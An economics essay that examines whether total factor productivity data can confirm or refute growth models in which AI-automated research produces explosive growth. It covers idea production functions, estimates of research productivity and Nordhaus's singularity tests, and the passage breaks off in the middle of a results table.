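# What productivity data can and cannot say about models of AI-driven explosive growth

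## What growth accounting measures and what takeoff models claim

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left over after subtracting the measured contributions of capital and labour. Statistical agencies calculate it every year, and economists treat it, with reservations, as the closest available measure of technical progress. It matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because several growth models imply that once AI does the work of researchers, technology and output will grow at an ever-increasing rate. This is usually called explosive growth or takeoff, and in the mathematics output becomes infinite in finite time. Sceptics reply that TFP has grown slowly for years despite computers and software. The strength of this objection depends on what TFP includes and what the models imply about it.

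### Splitting one year's growth

Take an economy in which capital K and labour L produce output Y, and a technology term A multiplies whatever the two inputs yield together: Y = A·F(K, L). Growth rates of multiplied quantities add, so over a short period

growth of Y = growth of A + e_K × growth of K + e_L × growth of L

Here e_K is the percentage rise in output from one per cent more capital, and e_L is the same for labour. Nobody observes these two numbers directly. The standard method, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow's work of 1957, substitutes shares of income for them. A firm in a competitive market keeps adding machines until the last one brings in just what it costs, and it hires workers on the same principle. It follows that capital's share of income, s, equals e_K, and that labour's share equals e_L. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, the shares sum to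 one. That gives the growth-accounting identity:

TFP growth = growth of Y − s × growth of K − (1 − s) × growth of L

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6 per cent in 2025, while capital input grew 2.7 per cent and labour input 1.1 per cent. The Bureau weights each type of capital by its estimated rental cost, so a dollar of servers, which lose their value within a few years, counts for more than a dollar of warehouse. For labour, it sorts hours by age, education and sex and weights each group by its share of the wage bill. Hours grew 0.4 per cent in 2025, and a shift towards better-paid groups (the labour composition term) added another 0.6 percentage points. The Bureau puts the combined growth of the two inputs at 1.7 per cent, which is consistent with a capital share of about 0.38.

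| US private nonfarm business, 2025 | Growth (%) | Weight | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.6 | | 2.6 |
| Capital input | 2.7 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Labour input | 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| TFP, by subtraction | | | 0.9 |

The published figure for TFP is 0.8, because the Bureau works from unrounded indexes. The difference of a tenth of a point is an eighth of that figure, though it would be trivial in most statistics.

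Press reports more often give labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the identity shows how the two measures are related:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + s × growth of capital per hour + (1 − s) × growth of labour composition

US labour productivity rose 2.2 per cent in 2025. Capital deepening, the growth of capital per hour, accounted for 0.9 points of that, labour composition for 0.4 and total factor productivity (TFP) for 0.8 (the parts don't sum to the total because of rounding). Suppose firms had filled new data centres fast enough to lift capital growth by five points, to 7.7 per cent, with technology unchanged. Output would have grown about 1.9 points faster and labour productivity would have risen 4.1 per cent, but TFP growth would still have been 0.8 per cent. An AI boom that works by giving each worker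 more machinery can therefore raise labour productivity growth substantially without raising TFP growth.

The split shows only the proximate causes of growth. Some of the capital deepening happened only because better technology made new machines worth buying. If capital grows in step with output over the long run, each point of TFP growth eventually leads to 1/(1 − s), or about 1.6, points of growth in output per hour. The 0.8 figure for 2025 therefore understates technology's full contribution.

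The residual also captures more than technological change. Hulten's *Total Factor Productivity: A Short Biography* calls it a "measure of our ignorance", with ample scope for measurement error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources and "other factors" among the residual's components.

### Where technology comes from in the models

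Traditional growth accounting calculates A as a residual, while modern growth theory explains that residual by economic forces, above all the discovery of new ideas (Fernald and Jones, 2014). Ideas are unusual in that one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from anyone else's. Jones (2021) builds his account on this property in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. More researchers produce more ideas, and every idea can raise everyone's income, so income per person depends on the number of researchers.

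The rule that turns research into technology is the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the flow of new technology. R is research input, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is the percentage rise in the flow of ideas from one per cent more research input at a given moment; it falls below one when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A makes its role plainer:

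g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of A. With β equal to one, for instance, twice the technology halves the growth rate that a given body of researchers can sustain.

For g to stay constant, the push from growing research must exactly offset the drag from rising difficulty. The push grows at λ times the growth rate of R and the drag at β times g. Setting them equal gives the steady growth rate:

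g = λ × (growth of R) / β

If λ/β is one third and research input grows 3 per cent a year, technology grows 1 per cent a year. If technology grows faster than this for a while, new ideas become harder to find faster than research input expands, and growth slows back to 1 per cent. If research input stops growing, technology keeps improving, but at a rate that falls towards zero. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous, meaning that research drives technology but steady growth requires research input to keep growing.

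For any test against data, it matters that this model implies steady TFP growth alongside a growing research force, and that economists use those same two trends to estimate β. It also matters whether growth has been at its long-run rate. Jones argues that US growth has run well above that rate for more than fifty years, because schooling rose, talent and capital moved to better uses, and a growing share of people went into research. None of these changes can continue indefinitely. A researcher who uses recent growth as the long-run rate in the steady-state formula will misjudge the parameters, and therefore what the model implies about AI.

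### When machines supply the research

The idea that machine research might speed up further machine research is older than economic models of it. The mathematician I. J. Good described a self-improving machine in 1965, and Ray Solomonoff and later Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the mathematics of such a process. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied an existing model of automation in factories and offices to the production of ideas. Growth models in which research is automated task by task build on that paper.

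In this model, research consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, so doing more of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. If f rises once and then stays constant, machines eventually become so plentiful that the human tasks limit research input. Research input jumps, but long-run growth returns to its old rate. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the same number of researchers concentrate on ever fewer tasks. Effective research input then grows exponentially even without more people, and technology grows faster, though still at a steady rate. Growth becomes explosive in this version only if f reaches one.

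At that point research input no longer depends on the number of people. The simplest assumption is that it is proportional to technology itself, R = cA, since better technology means more or better artificial researchers. Substituting into the growth equation takes one line:

g = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down now depends on the sign of λ − β. If β is larger, growth slows as technology advances, even with the feedback. If the two are equal, growth is constant. If λ is larger, every advance raises the growth rate, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues fix λ at one, so their condition reduces to β below one.

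Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, get to the same condition by way of output. They keep people indispensable in ordinary production, so that output is proportional to A times the labour force, and let capital replace researchers. Capital grows with output, hence research input grows at the rate of A plus the rate of the labour force, n. Put that into the steady-growth formula and solve:

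g = λ(g + n)/β, so g = λn/(β − λ)

This holds only while β exceeds λ. With λ/β at one third, the estimate they take from the literature, fully automating research raises the steady growth rate from n/3 to n/2. If the labour force grows 1 per cent a year, growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, which is far from explosive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to many sectors, where research in one sector contributes to research in others.

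What would a statistician see if λ did exceed β? Write g₀ for the growth rate at the moment the feedback begins. The equation has an exact solution, in which the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) g₀ t)

and becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β) g₀) years. Take λ − β of one half and initial growth of 1 per cent. The explosion arrives in 200 years. After ten years growth stands at 1.05 per cent, after twenty at 1.11, after a hundred at 2. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded TFP growth of 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025, so a decade of this explosive path would vanish inside the ordinary wobble from one year to the next. If growth starts from 4 per cent instead, the same λ and β bring the explosion forward to 50 years.

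A higher starting rate is plausible, because automation would probably come with a jump in research input. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, given software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the AI chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A surge in research effort could therefore raise TFP growth sharply whether or not λ exceeds β. Although a burst of TFP growth would be good evidence that machines had begun to do research, it would be rather poor evidence that growth was going to explode. Economists would have to wait to see whether the burst faded.

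The models' predictions also depend on how much of the research machines do. Until machines do most of it, the models imply that TFP grows at its ordinary steady rate. Slow TFP growth in 2025 can be evidence against the claim that a strong feedback loop was already running through the economy at large, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once f approaches one.

One kind of acceleration would leave TFP growth flat. Aghion and colleagues consider full automation of goods production, with technology improving at a constant rate g set outside the model. Output is then technology A times capital K, and a lack of workers doesn't limit capital accumulation. Output growth equals g plus sA minus depreciation, where s here is the share of output invested. Because A keeps rising, output growth rises without limit, although it is finite at every date. (They call this a Type I explosion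 and reserve Type II for infinite output in finite time.) Capital's share of income is one in this economy, so growth accounting subtracts all of capital's growth from output growth, and TFP growth is g every year. Evidence against this model would therefore have to come from capital's share and the growth of capital, rather than from flat TFP growth.

Whether λ exceeds β for artificial researchers is disputed, and evidence from human research may not settle the question. Trammell and Korinek give reasons why the parameters could shift. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger, well-integrated system, which might raise λ. A large model might also consider more existing ideas at once and find combinations that people miss, which would lower β. Aghion and colleagues accept that a machine could master more existing knowledge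 than a person can, but they point out that if ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are gone, machines face the same difficulty. Neither side has data on fully automated research, because it does not yet exist.

Historical growth rates of research and technology together determine the ratio λ/β, but Trammell and Korinek note that they cannot show whether both numbers are high or both are close to zero. The ratio is enough to determine whether growth explodes, but the speed of the explosion depends on the difference, λ − β, which the same data do not determine. If λ is close to zero because experiments have to be done in sequence, then even a vast number of artificial researchers would only raise growth to a ceiling, where it would stay.

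### Software efficiency, technology and measured TFP

Arguments about takeoff often slide between quantities that have little in common beyond the letter A.

AI software efficiency is the amount of useful work a program gets from a unit of computing power. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that it improves fast enough to roughly halve the computation needed for many AI capabilities each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, a rise in efficiency alone eventually stalls because some tasks still need people. He uses the same idea production function as above, but his A is the level of frontier AI technology. The claim that A could explode with computing hardware and human researchers held fixed is therefore about the AI industry. Extending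 it to national output requires further assumptions about how much of the economy AI can improve.

Doubling the efficiency of software can have an enormous or negligible effect on the economy, depending on how much the economy spends on that software. If, hypothetically, AI services made up 0.1 per cent of all costs, doubling their efficiency would raise output from given inputs by about 0.07 per cent, less than the rounding in the official figures. If they made up 1 per cent of costs, the gain would be 0.7 per cent, nearly as large as all of US TFP growth in 2025. Aghion and colleagues point out that economic growth has not accelerated since the Second World War, even though computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11.

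In most growth models, A is economy-wide technology, the whole stock of ideas that firms and researchers can draw on. It has no natural unit, as Tadepalli notes about AI technology in his own model. If we measure technology by A² instead of A, its growth rate doubles and β halves, though nothing in the world has changed. An estimate of β therefore means little unless its author specifies what A is, and the rule "λ greater than β" applies only when A is scaled so that research input is proportional to it.

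Measured TFP differs from this A even in principle. In the production function that Fernald and Jones use, technology multiplies labour alone, so a one per cent rise in A raises TFP by only 1 − s per cent, or about 0.62 per cent with the 2025 capital share. The gap is wider in official accounts because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software and research and development as capital assets. Research and development contributed 0.7 of the 2.7 points of capital input growth in 2024. Many of the ideas that a growth theorist would include in A therefore count as capital, and the Bureau subtracts their contribution before arriving at TFP. The benefits that spill over to firms other than the one that paid for the research remain in TFP, and the Bureau estimates that they added 0.3 points to TFP growth in 2024.

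### What a failed prediction refutes

Economists can derive a prediction about a published statistic from a takeoff model only by also assuming that income shares equal the true effects of capital and labour on output, that price indexes separate real growth from inflation, and that the input measures capture quality. If TFP then fails to accelerate as predicted, the model or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure alone does not show which.

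If the assumption about shares is wrong, the error in TFP growth is larger when capital and labour grow at very different rates, as they would in a takeoff driven by machines. The error is the gap between the true and assumed weights on capital times the gap between capital growth and labour growth. Suppose one per cent more capital raised output by 0.5 per cent, but income shares gave a weight of 0.38. For 2025 the error would be 0.12 × 1.6, or about 0.2 points. If capital grew 20 per cent a year and labour still grew 1.1 per cent, it would be 2.3 points, more than TFP growth in any normal year.

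Errors in measuring prices and quality affect TFP more directly. If the price index overstates inflation by half a percentage point, output growth and TFP growth will both be half a point too low. If statisticians overstate capital growth, they subtract too much from output growth, and TFP growth is again too low. Revisions to past years, which reflect changes in measurement rather than technology, give a rough idea of the size of these errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) first estimated 2024 TFP growth in private business at 1.3 per cent, then raised it to 1.5, partly because it cut its estimate of capital input growth from 2.9 to 2.6 per cent. By the following March, the TFP estimate was 1.6 per cent.

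Statisticians correct for only some of these problems. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a quarterly series for the US business sector, adjusts for labour quality, the mix of capital and utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The utilisation adjustment can reverse the sign of measured growth. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP rose but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell. The series does not correct for imperfect competition or for the movement of resources between firms and industries, because quarterly data are not detailed enough. Anyone who tests a takeoff model against this series assumes that these omissions do not affect the result.

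Defenders of takeoff models still cannot dismiss every unfavourable number as mismeasurement. The models' distinctive claim is that growth accelerates, and a constant error cannot hide acceleration. If statisticians have understated TFP growth by half a percentage point every year since 1990, correcting the error raises growth by the same amount in every year and leaves the trend unchanged. For an explosion to be under way while measured TFP growth stays flat, the error must increase each year by about as much as true growth does.

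## Rising research effort and steady productivity growth

Economists have already used TFP data to reject one family of growth models, the family in which a takeoff would come most easily. The first models to explain technology by research, which date from around 1990, put no brake on discovery. They set β to zero, so the growth equation shrinks to

g = δ R^λ

A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth, and a larger number produces faster growth for as long as it stays larger. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If the researchers are machines whose number rises in proportion to the level of technology, growth explodes for any λ above zero.

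Charles Jones compared this prediction with US data in 1995. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, report his finding that the number of US scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while neither TFP nor output per person had grown any faster. In the models, a fivefold rise should have lifted TFP growth from, say, 1.4 per cent a year to 7 per cent if λ is one, or to about 3 per cent if λ is one half. Revisions to official TFP growth are usually a few tenths of a percentage point, so measurement error could not plausibly explain the gap. Howitt had co-written one of the rejected models, and he and Ha accept that the evidence "effectively refuted" the first generation of models.

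If productivity growth stays steady while research effort rises, something is offsetting the extra researchers. In a semi-endogenous model the offset is β, and economists can estimate its size.

### Measuring the brake

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as TFP growth divided by research effort. For TFP growth, they use decade averages starting in the 1930s. From 1950 onwards, they use the official series for private business and add back the contribution of R&D and other intellectual property, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics subtracts as capital. This brings the series closer to A in the growth models. They measure research effort by dividing national spending on intellectual property (mostly R&D, but also software, films, books and music) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result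 is roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired.

Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 per cent a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. By this measure, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

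If λ is one, research productivity is g/R = δ A^(−β), so it falls by β per cent whenever technology rises by one per cent. Technology grew about 1.5 per cent a year and research productivity fell about 5 per cent a year, which makes β a little over 3. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.1, compared with 3.4 in the 2017 working paper version.

The estimate of β also depends on the wage series used to deflate research spending. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues let graduate wages grow one percentage point a year faster, in case the average ability of graduates has fallen, and β drops to 2.5. Dividing spending by GDP per person instead gives 2.6. Changing the deflator can therefore move β by more than half a point, even with the same TFP data.

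The estimates for single technologies vary far more, from 0.2 for computer chips to 7.2 for corn yields. On one measure of research spending, β for cotton is negative, meaning that research productivity rose. These estimates can't be compared directly with the economy-wide figure because A is measured in different units, such as bushels per acre for corn and transistors per chip for computer chips.

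### How an error in TFP growth passes into β

When growth is steady, the semi-endogenous model gives β = λ × (growth of R) / g, where R is research input and g is TFP growth. If measured TFP growth is too low, the estimate of β is too high. For example, if λ is one and research input grows 4 per cent a year, β is 4 per cent divided by g.

| TFP growth (% a year) | Implied β | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
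| 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If statisticians had understated TFP growth by half a percentage point every year, true growth would be 1.8 per cent rather than 1.3, and β would be 2.2 rather than 3.1. A constant error like this would not affect a test for acceleration, but it would affect any forecast that uses β.

The half-point error matters more for takeoff than TFP growth alone suggests, because the threshold for explosive growth, a ratio λ/β of one, applies only when A is scaled in proportion to research input. In Trammell and Korinek's model, where capital does the research, research input grows with output, and each point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.6 points to output per person. On that scale, technology grew 2.1 per cent a year rather than 1.3, β is 1.9, and the half-point error lowers it to 1.4. Without this rescaling, a ratio of one would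 require TFP growth of 4 per cent, so official figures would have to understate growth by 2.7 points every year for decades.

Suppose research input grew 3 per cent a year instead of 4, a reduction the size of the first wage adjustment in the appendix. Together with the half-point error, this puts β at about 1.03, almost exactly at the threshold. This requires all the errors to run in the same direction, which nobody has shown. Still, the economy-wide estimate of 3.1 looks far above the threshold mainly because it is in units of TFP.

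Errors that change over time affect β through another route. When growth isn't steady, the formula becomes

β = (λ × growth of R − growth rate of g) / g

In the data that Bloom and colleagues use, research effort grew 4.3 per cent a year and g shrank by about 0.8 per cent a year, and these add up to the 5.1 in the numerator. If the slowdown in TFP were due to worsening measurement, the numerator would be 4.3 and β would be about 2.6. Correcting the average of g as well would lower β further.

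### The Schumpeterian reply

Ha and Howitt accept that research has to keep growing to sustain growth in an expanding economy, but they reject the idea that β is the reason. In their preferred models a larger economy has more product lines, and research spread over more product lines does less for each of them. Writing Q for the number of product lines,

g = δ (R/Q)^λ

Economists call these models Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter's account of growth through innovation. Within a product line, β is zero. Research and product lines expand together, so growth stays steady as long as a constant share of resources goes to research. In the semi-endogenous model, steady growth requires research input that keeps growing.

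These differing requirements can be tested against data from the second half of the twentieth century. Growth in the number of R&D workers in five large industrial countries slowed by more than two-thirds after 1953. US TFP growth averaged 1.4 per cent a year between 1950 and 2000, with no significant trend. R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of US GDP from 1957 to 2000. Productivity growth therefore held steady while the share of GDP spent on R&D was steady and growth in research input slowed, as the Schumpeterian models imply.

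If the semi-endogenous model is right and TFP growth is stable, the logarithms of research input and TFP may both drift upwards, but some fixed combination of them should not (such series are called cointegrated). Ha and Howitt test for this relation with three measures of research input and don't find it. They find no drift in any of seven measures of research relative to the size of the economy. They also use each theory to forecast TFP, and the semi-endogenous forecasts do worse because they keep predicting a slowdown that had not arrived by 2000.

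That end date matters because TFP growth had recovered in the 1990s but, as Jones notes, has slowed since around 2003. The forecasts of a slowdown therefore look better now than they did then, though slower growth of research may not be the cause of the slowdown. The statistical tests are also less conclusive than they sound. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that failing to find a relation doesn't prove there is none, and that long lags between research and its effects could hide one.

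The result depends largely on how the research share is measured. In Ha and Howitt's own data, R&D spending as a share of GDP has no significant trend, but the ratio of R&D workers in the five countries to US employment rose each year by about 2 per cent of its average. According to the Schumpeterian equation, such a rise should have increased TFP growth, but it didn't.

Later tests have not settled the dispute. Madsen, in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, uses a century of data from rich countries and finds support for the Schumpeterian models. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, reaches the same conclusion with US data for 1960 to 2007. Fedderke and Liu, in *Accounting for Productivity Growth*, find that a panel of countries supports the Schumpeterian models, while a panel of manufacturing sectors in rich countries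 supports the semi-endogenous ones.

Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviews 17 such studies. He finds much support for the Schumpeterian models, but at least one serious flaw in every study that provides it. Some, for instance, treat every patent as the same amount of knowledge, and others interpolate missing R&D data. His own tests use TFP and uninterpolated counts of researchers for the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, and they favour the semi-endogenous models. Because the results in this literature change with how missing years are treated, it is not strong evidence for either view.

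Evidence from individual firms and products is more direct, because the Schumpeterian models imply constant research productivity within each product line. Bloom and colleagues compare sales growth with R&D spending in 469 US listed firms across three decades, and find that research productivity fell by a factor of 9 on average. It was roughly constant in only about 4 per cent of the firms. The sample is selective, since it includes only firms that report R&D and the main version also drops decades in which a firm's sales shrank, although relaxing this second condition changes little. Sales are also a crude measure of ideas. But the crops and the computer chips show a similar pattern, and together these cases seem to measure research productivity within product lines better than another half-century of national totals would.

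Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on entirely new products could have constant productivity while research on existing ones gets harder, provided that the amount of research going into new products hasn't risen. They consider this unlikely because no existing growth model explains why that amount wouldn't rise as the population grows.

The choice between the two families matters a good deal for takeoff, because Schumpeterian models can imply either explosive growth or a ceiling on growth, depending on how product lines multiply. In one version, product lines multiply with the human population, because more people means more potential founders of new firms. Machine researchers would then raise R without raising Q. With R proportional to A and a constant population, growth becomes δ (cA/Q)^λ, which explodes for any positive λ. If product lines instead multiply with the scale of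 production, growth depends on the share of output spent on research, and it has a ceiling because that share cannot exceed one. A sceptic who prefers the Schumpeterian models therefore can't also cite a β of 3 against a takeoff, and would have to argue instead that machines create new product lines as fast as they create research.

### Why past growth was transitional

In the semi-endogenous model, all long-run growth in income per person comes from population growth. US GDP per person has grown about 2 per cent a year since 1950, and Jones calculates how much of that growth came from population growth and how much from other sources.

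| Source of US growth since 1950 | Points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent and capital | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The last three rows before the total add up to TFP growth of 1.3 per cent. Jones measures TFP as a multiplier on labour alone, so this figure is a different quantity from the 1.3 in the table of β values. Population growth accounts for about a sixth of the total, which Jones rounds to about 20 per cent.

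Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and some rows are better supported than others. Schooling rose by slightly under one year per decade during the twentieth century, and a year of schooling raises earnings by 5 to 7 per cent, which gives the 0.5. The 0.3 for allocation comes from research on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, who moved into occupations that had been closed to them. Other work suggests that allocation within manufacturing got worse, though much of that apparent decline may be measurement error.

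The remaining 1.0 percentage point is the growth of ideas. Jones assumes that λ/β is one third and that the labour force grows 1 per cent a year. Population then contributes a third of a point, and research intensity must have risen 2 per cent a year to supply the rest. If λ/β were one half, population would contribute 0.5 points and research intensity would have risen only 1 per cent a year. Jones notes that two numbers, the ratio and the growth of research intensity, have to be estimated to explain one.

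The accounting also affects the error in β. If research input grew 3 per cent a year and one counted all 1.3 points of TFP growth as ideas, β would be 2.3. Excluding the 0.3 points due to better allocation raises it to 3. Counting better allocation as ideas therefore biases β downward, whereas understating TFP growth biases it upward. Since Jones's units are already those of output per person, this downward bias is a reason not to assume that the true β is close to one.

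Every source in the table except population growth has a limit. The share of people in work or in research can't exceed one, people can spend only part of a finite life in school, and allocation can't improve once it is perfect. A rise in any of them lifts the level of income permanently but adds to growth only while the rise continues. Schooling has largely stopped rising, with high-school and college graduation rates levelling off since the 1990s. Once these sources are exhausted, on Jones's assumptions, ideas will grow by a third of one per cent a year in the long run.

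How quickly growth returns to its long-run rate depends on β. For a long-run rate of 1 per cent, Jones calculates how many years growth takes to fall halfway back after something has pushed it up.

| β | Starting from 2% | Starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

The effect of a one-off surge in machine research on growth would fade on the same schedule. If the surge lifted TFP growth to 4 per cent and β were 3, growth would fall back to 2.5 per cent within about seven years. If β were 1, the same decline would take 22 years.

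Without AI, the semi-endogenous model implies that TFP growth will slowly decline as the old sources run out. Under Jones's formula, with his long-run rate of a third of one per cent and β at 3, the growth of ideas falls from 1.0 to about 0.67 per cent a year over 29 years. Constant TFP growth over such a period could therefore mean that a new source of research, possibly AI, had replaced the old ones. A drift of about a hundredth of a percentage point a year is too small to detect in annual TFP data, so testing this would require measuring research input as well.

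### R&D's share in the official accounts

Bloom and colleagues attribute all TFP growth to research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's 2025 article for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, instead estimates how much of it comes from R&D. They cite Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, when TFP grew by 0.8 per cent a year and labour productivity by 1.9 per cent. For publicly funded R&D, they use Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens's estimate that it accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. On these estimates, R&D accounts for half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth, and the rest comes from capital deepening, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

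Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating ordinary work would raise output far more than automating research. They think a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They also expect broad automation to accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, so their disagreement with other accounts of takeoff is about how it would happen.

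The figure of one fifth is too low because it omits the investing firm's own return on R&D. The accounts treat R&D as a capital asset, so that return appears under capital deepening, where Erdil and Barnett don't count it. In 2024 it added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to output growth. The 0.2 points for private R&D are an estimate of the spillovers alone, which statisticians don't observe directly.

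The 0.4 points of TFP growth from R&D lead to about 0.65 points of labour productivity growth, or a third of the total, once the capital deepening that new technology causes is included. If all 0.8 points of TFP growth came from R&D, its share would be about two thirds. The official data are compatible with any share in this range, depending on how large the spillovers are.

One way to judge spillovers is to compare the cost of research with the value of the growth it produces, an approach that the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers developed in 2020. Suppose a year of R&D costs 2.5 per cent of GDP and permanently raises output by 0.4 per cent, the contribution to growth that Erdil and Barnett allow. If future income is discounted at 5 per cent a year, the gain is worth 0.4/0.05, or 8 per cent of a year's GDP, a little over three times the cost. If R&D produces all 0.8 points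 of growth, the ratio is above six. Delays between research and its use would lower both ratios. A small contribution to growth is therefore compatible with a very high social return, because the country spends so little on research.

High spillovers both weaken and support Erdil and Barnett's argument. They raise the social value of automated research but leave the firm doing the research with little of that value, so AI companies may earn more by selling their systems for other work. Erdil and Barnett make this second point themselves, and it is a good reason to expect commercial AI to be used mostly for ordinary jobs.

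Their main quantitative comparison is between the elasticities of output with respect to labour and R&D. They put the labour elasticity at about 0.6 and imply an R&D elasticity of about 0.12. They note that even if research produced all TFP growth, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues would give an R&D elasticity of only about 0.3. This elasticity is λ/β, and a value of 0.32 means that permanently doubling research would eventually raise TFP by 25 per cent. Doubling labour would raise output by about 52 per cent, and sooner.

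But doubling labour in general takes much more AI than doubling research labour. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D, by Erdil and Barnett's own figures. Dividing each elasticity by the relative spending gives 0.6/20, or 0.03, for general labour and 0.12 to 0.3 for research. An additional unit of AI labour would thus raise long-run output four to ten times as much in research as elsewhere, at least while AI labour is scarce compared with the human workforce. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion holds in a world with enough AI to replace workers everywhere, where the larger elasticity means the larger gain in output, but not for the first few million artificial workers, unless private incentives keep them out of research.

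Erdil and Barnett doubt that there will be a long period when machines can do research but not other jobs. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform required nothing beyond abstract reasoning; the others involved handling samples, running equipment or directing studies. If they are right, machines will take over much ordinary work before they do most research, and a takeoff would show up first in investment and capital's share of income, and later in TFP growth.

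## Nordhaus's six tests for an approaching economic singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus has tested for a takeoff that would show up in investment and capital's share of income. Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model in which information technology takes over from labour, derived six predictions from it and checked them against US data. He defined a singularity as output growth above 20 per cent a year, concluded that it was not near, and invited others to repeat the tests as new data came in. Nordhaus (2017), a revision under the same title, replaced two of the six, and a journal published the final version as Nordhaus (2021).

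### Acceleration through substitution

The model has two inputs, labour L and information capital K, which stands for computers, software and similar assets:

Y = F(AK, L)

Technology A multiplies capital alone. It improves at a constant rate h, which Nordhaus fixes in advance, so research plays no part. A constant share of output goes into new capital. With s for capital's share of income, as before, and n for the growth rate of labour,

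growth of Y = s × (h + growth of K) + (1 − s) × n

Capital's share of income, s, depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour. If σ is below one, a shortage of workers soon limits how much cheap computing can add to output. Capital's share then falls towards zero and output eventually grows at n, however fast computers improve. If σ is exactly one, s never changes and growth settles at a constant rate. If σ is above one, firms keep replacing workers with capital, s rises towards one, and the number of workers eventually stops limiting output.

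Output is then proportional to AK, which produces what Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion, in which growth rises without limit but stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus does not distinguish this kind of explosion from growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

Nordhaus simulates the case with constant labour, h at 10 per cent a year and σ at 1.25. Output growth becomes extremely high after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income is shrinking towards zero. Capital's share is about 80 per cent when output growth passes 20 per cent.

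The wait is long because s moves slowly. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. If K grows 5 per cent a year on top of the 10 per cent improvement in A, the ratio grows by 0.2 × 15, or 3 per cent a year. Starting from the US weight of 0.38, capital's share then takes just over 60 years to reach 80 per cent. With σ at 1.08, it takes about 170 years.

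TFP growth in this economy is s × h, because growth accounting subtracts the growth of K but not the improvement in A. It would start at 3.8 per cent a year and rise towards a limit of 10 per cent, while output growth has no limit. If statisticians counted better machines as more capital, which they try to do for computers, measured TFP growth would rise less or not at all.

Nordhaus also considers consumer demand. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, average growth would rise towards the growth rate of the industries that make them, but not above it, so demand alone cannot produce a singularity. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, spending has tended to shift slightly the other way, lowering consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

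### The 2015 results

| Prediction | US data in the 2015 paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth rises | 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, drifting slightly down | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up 0.2 points a year since 1990, nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Passes |
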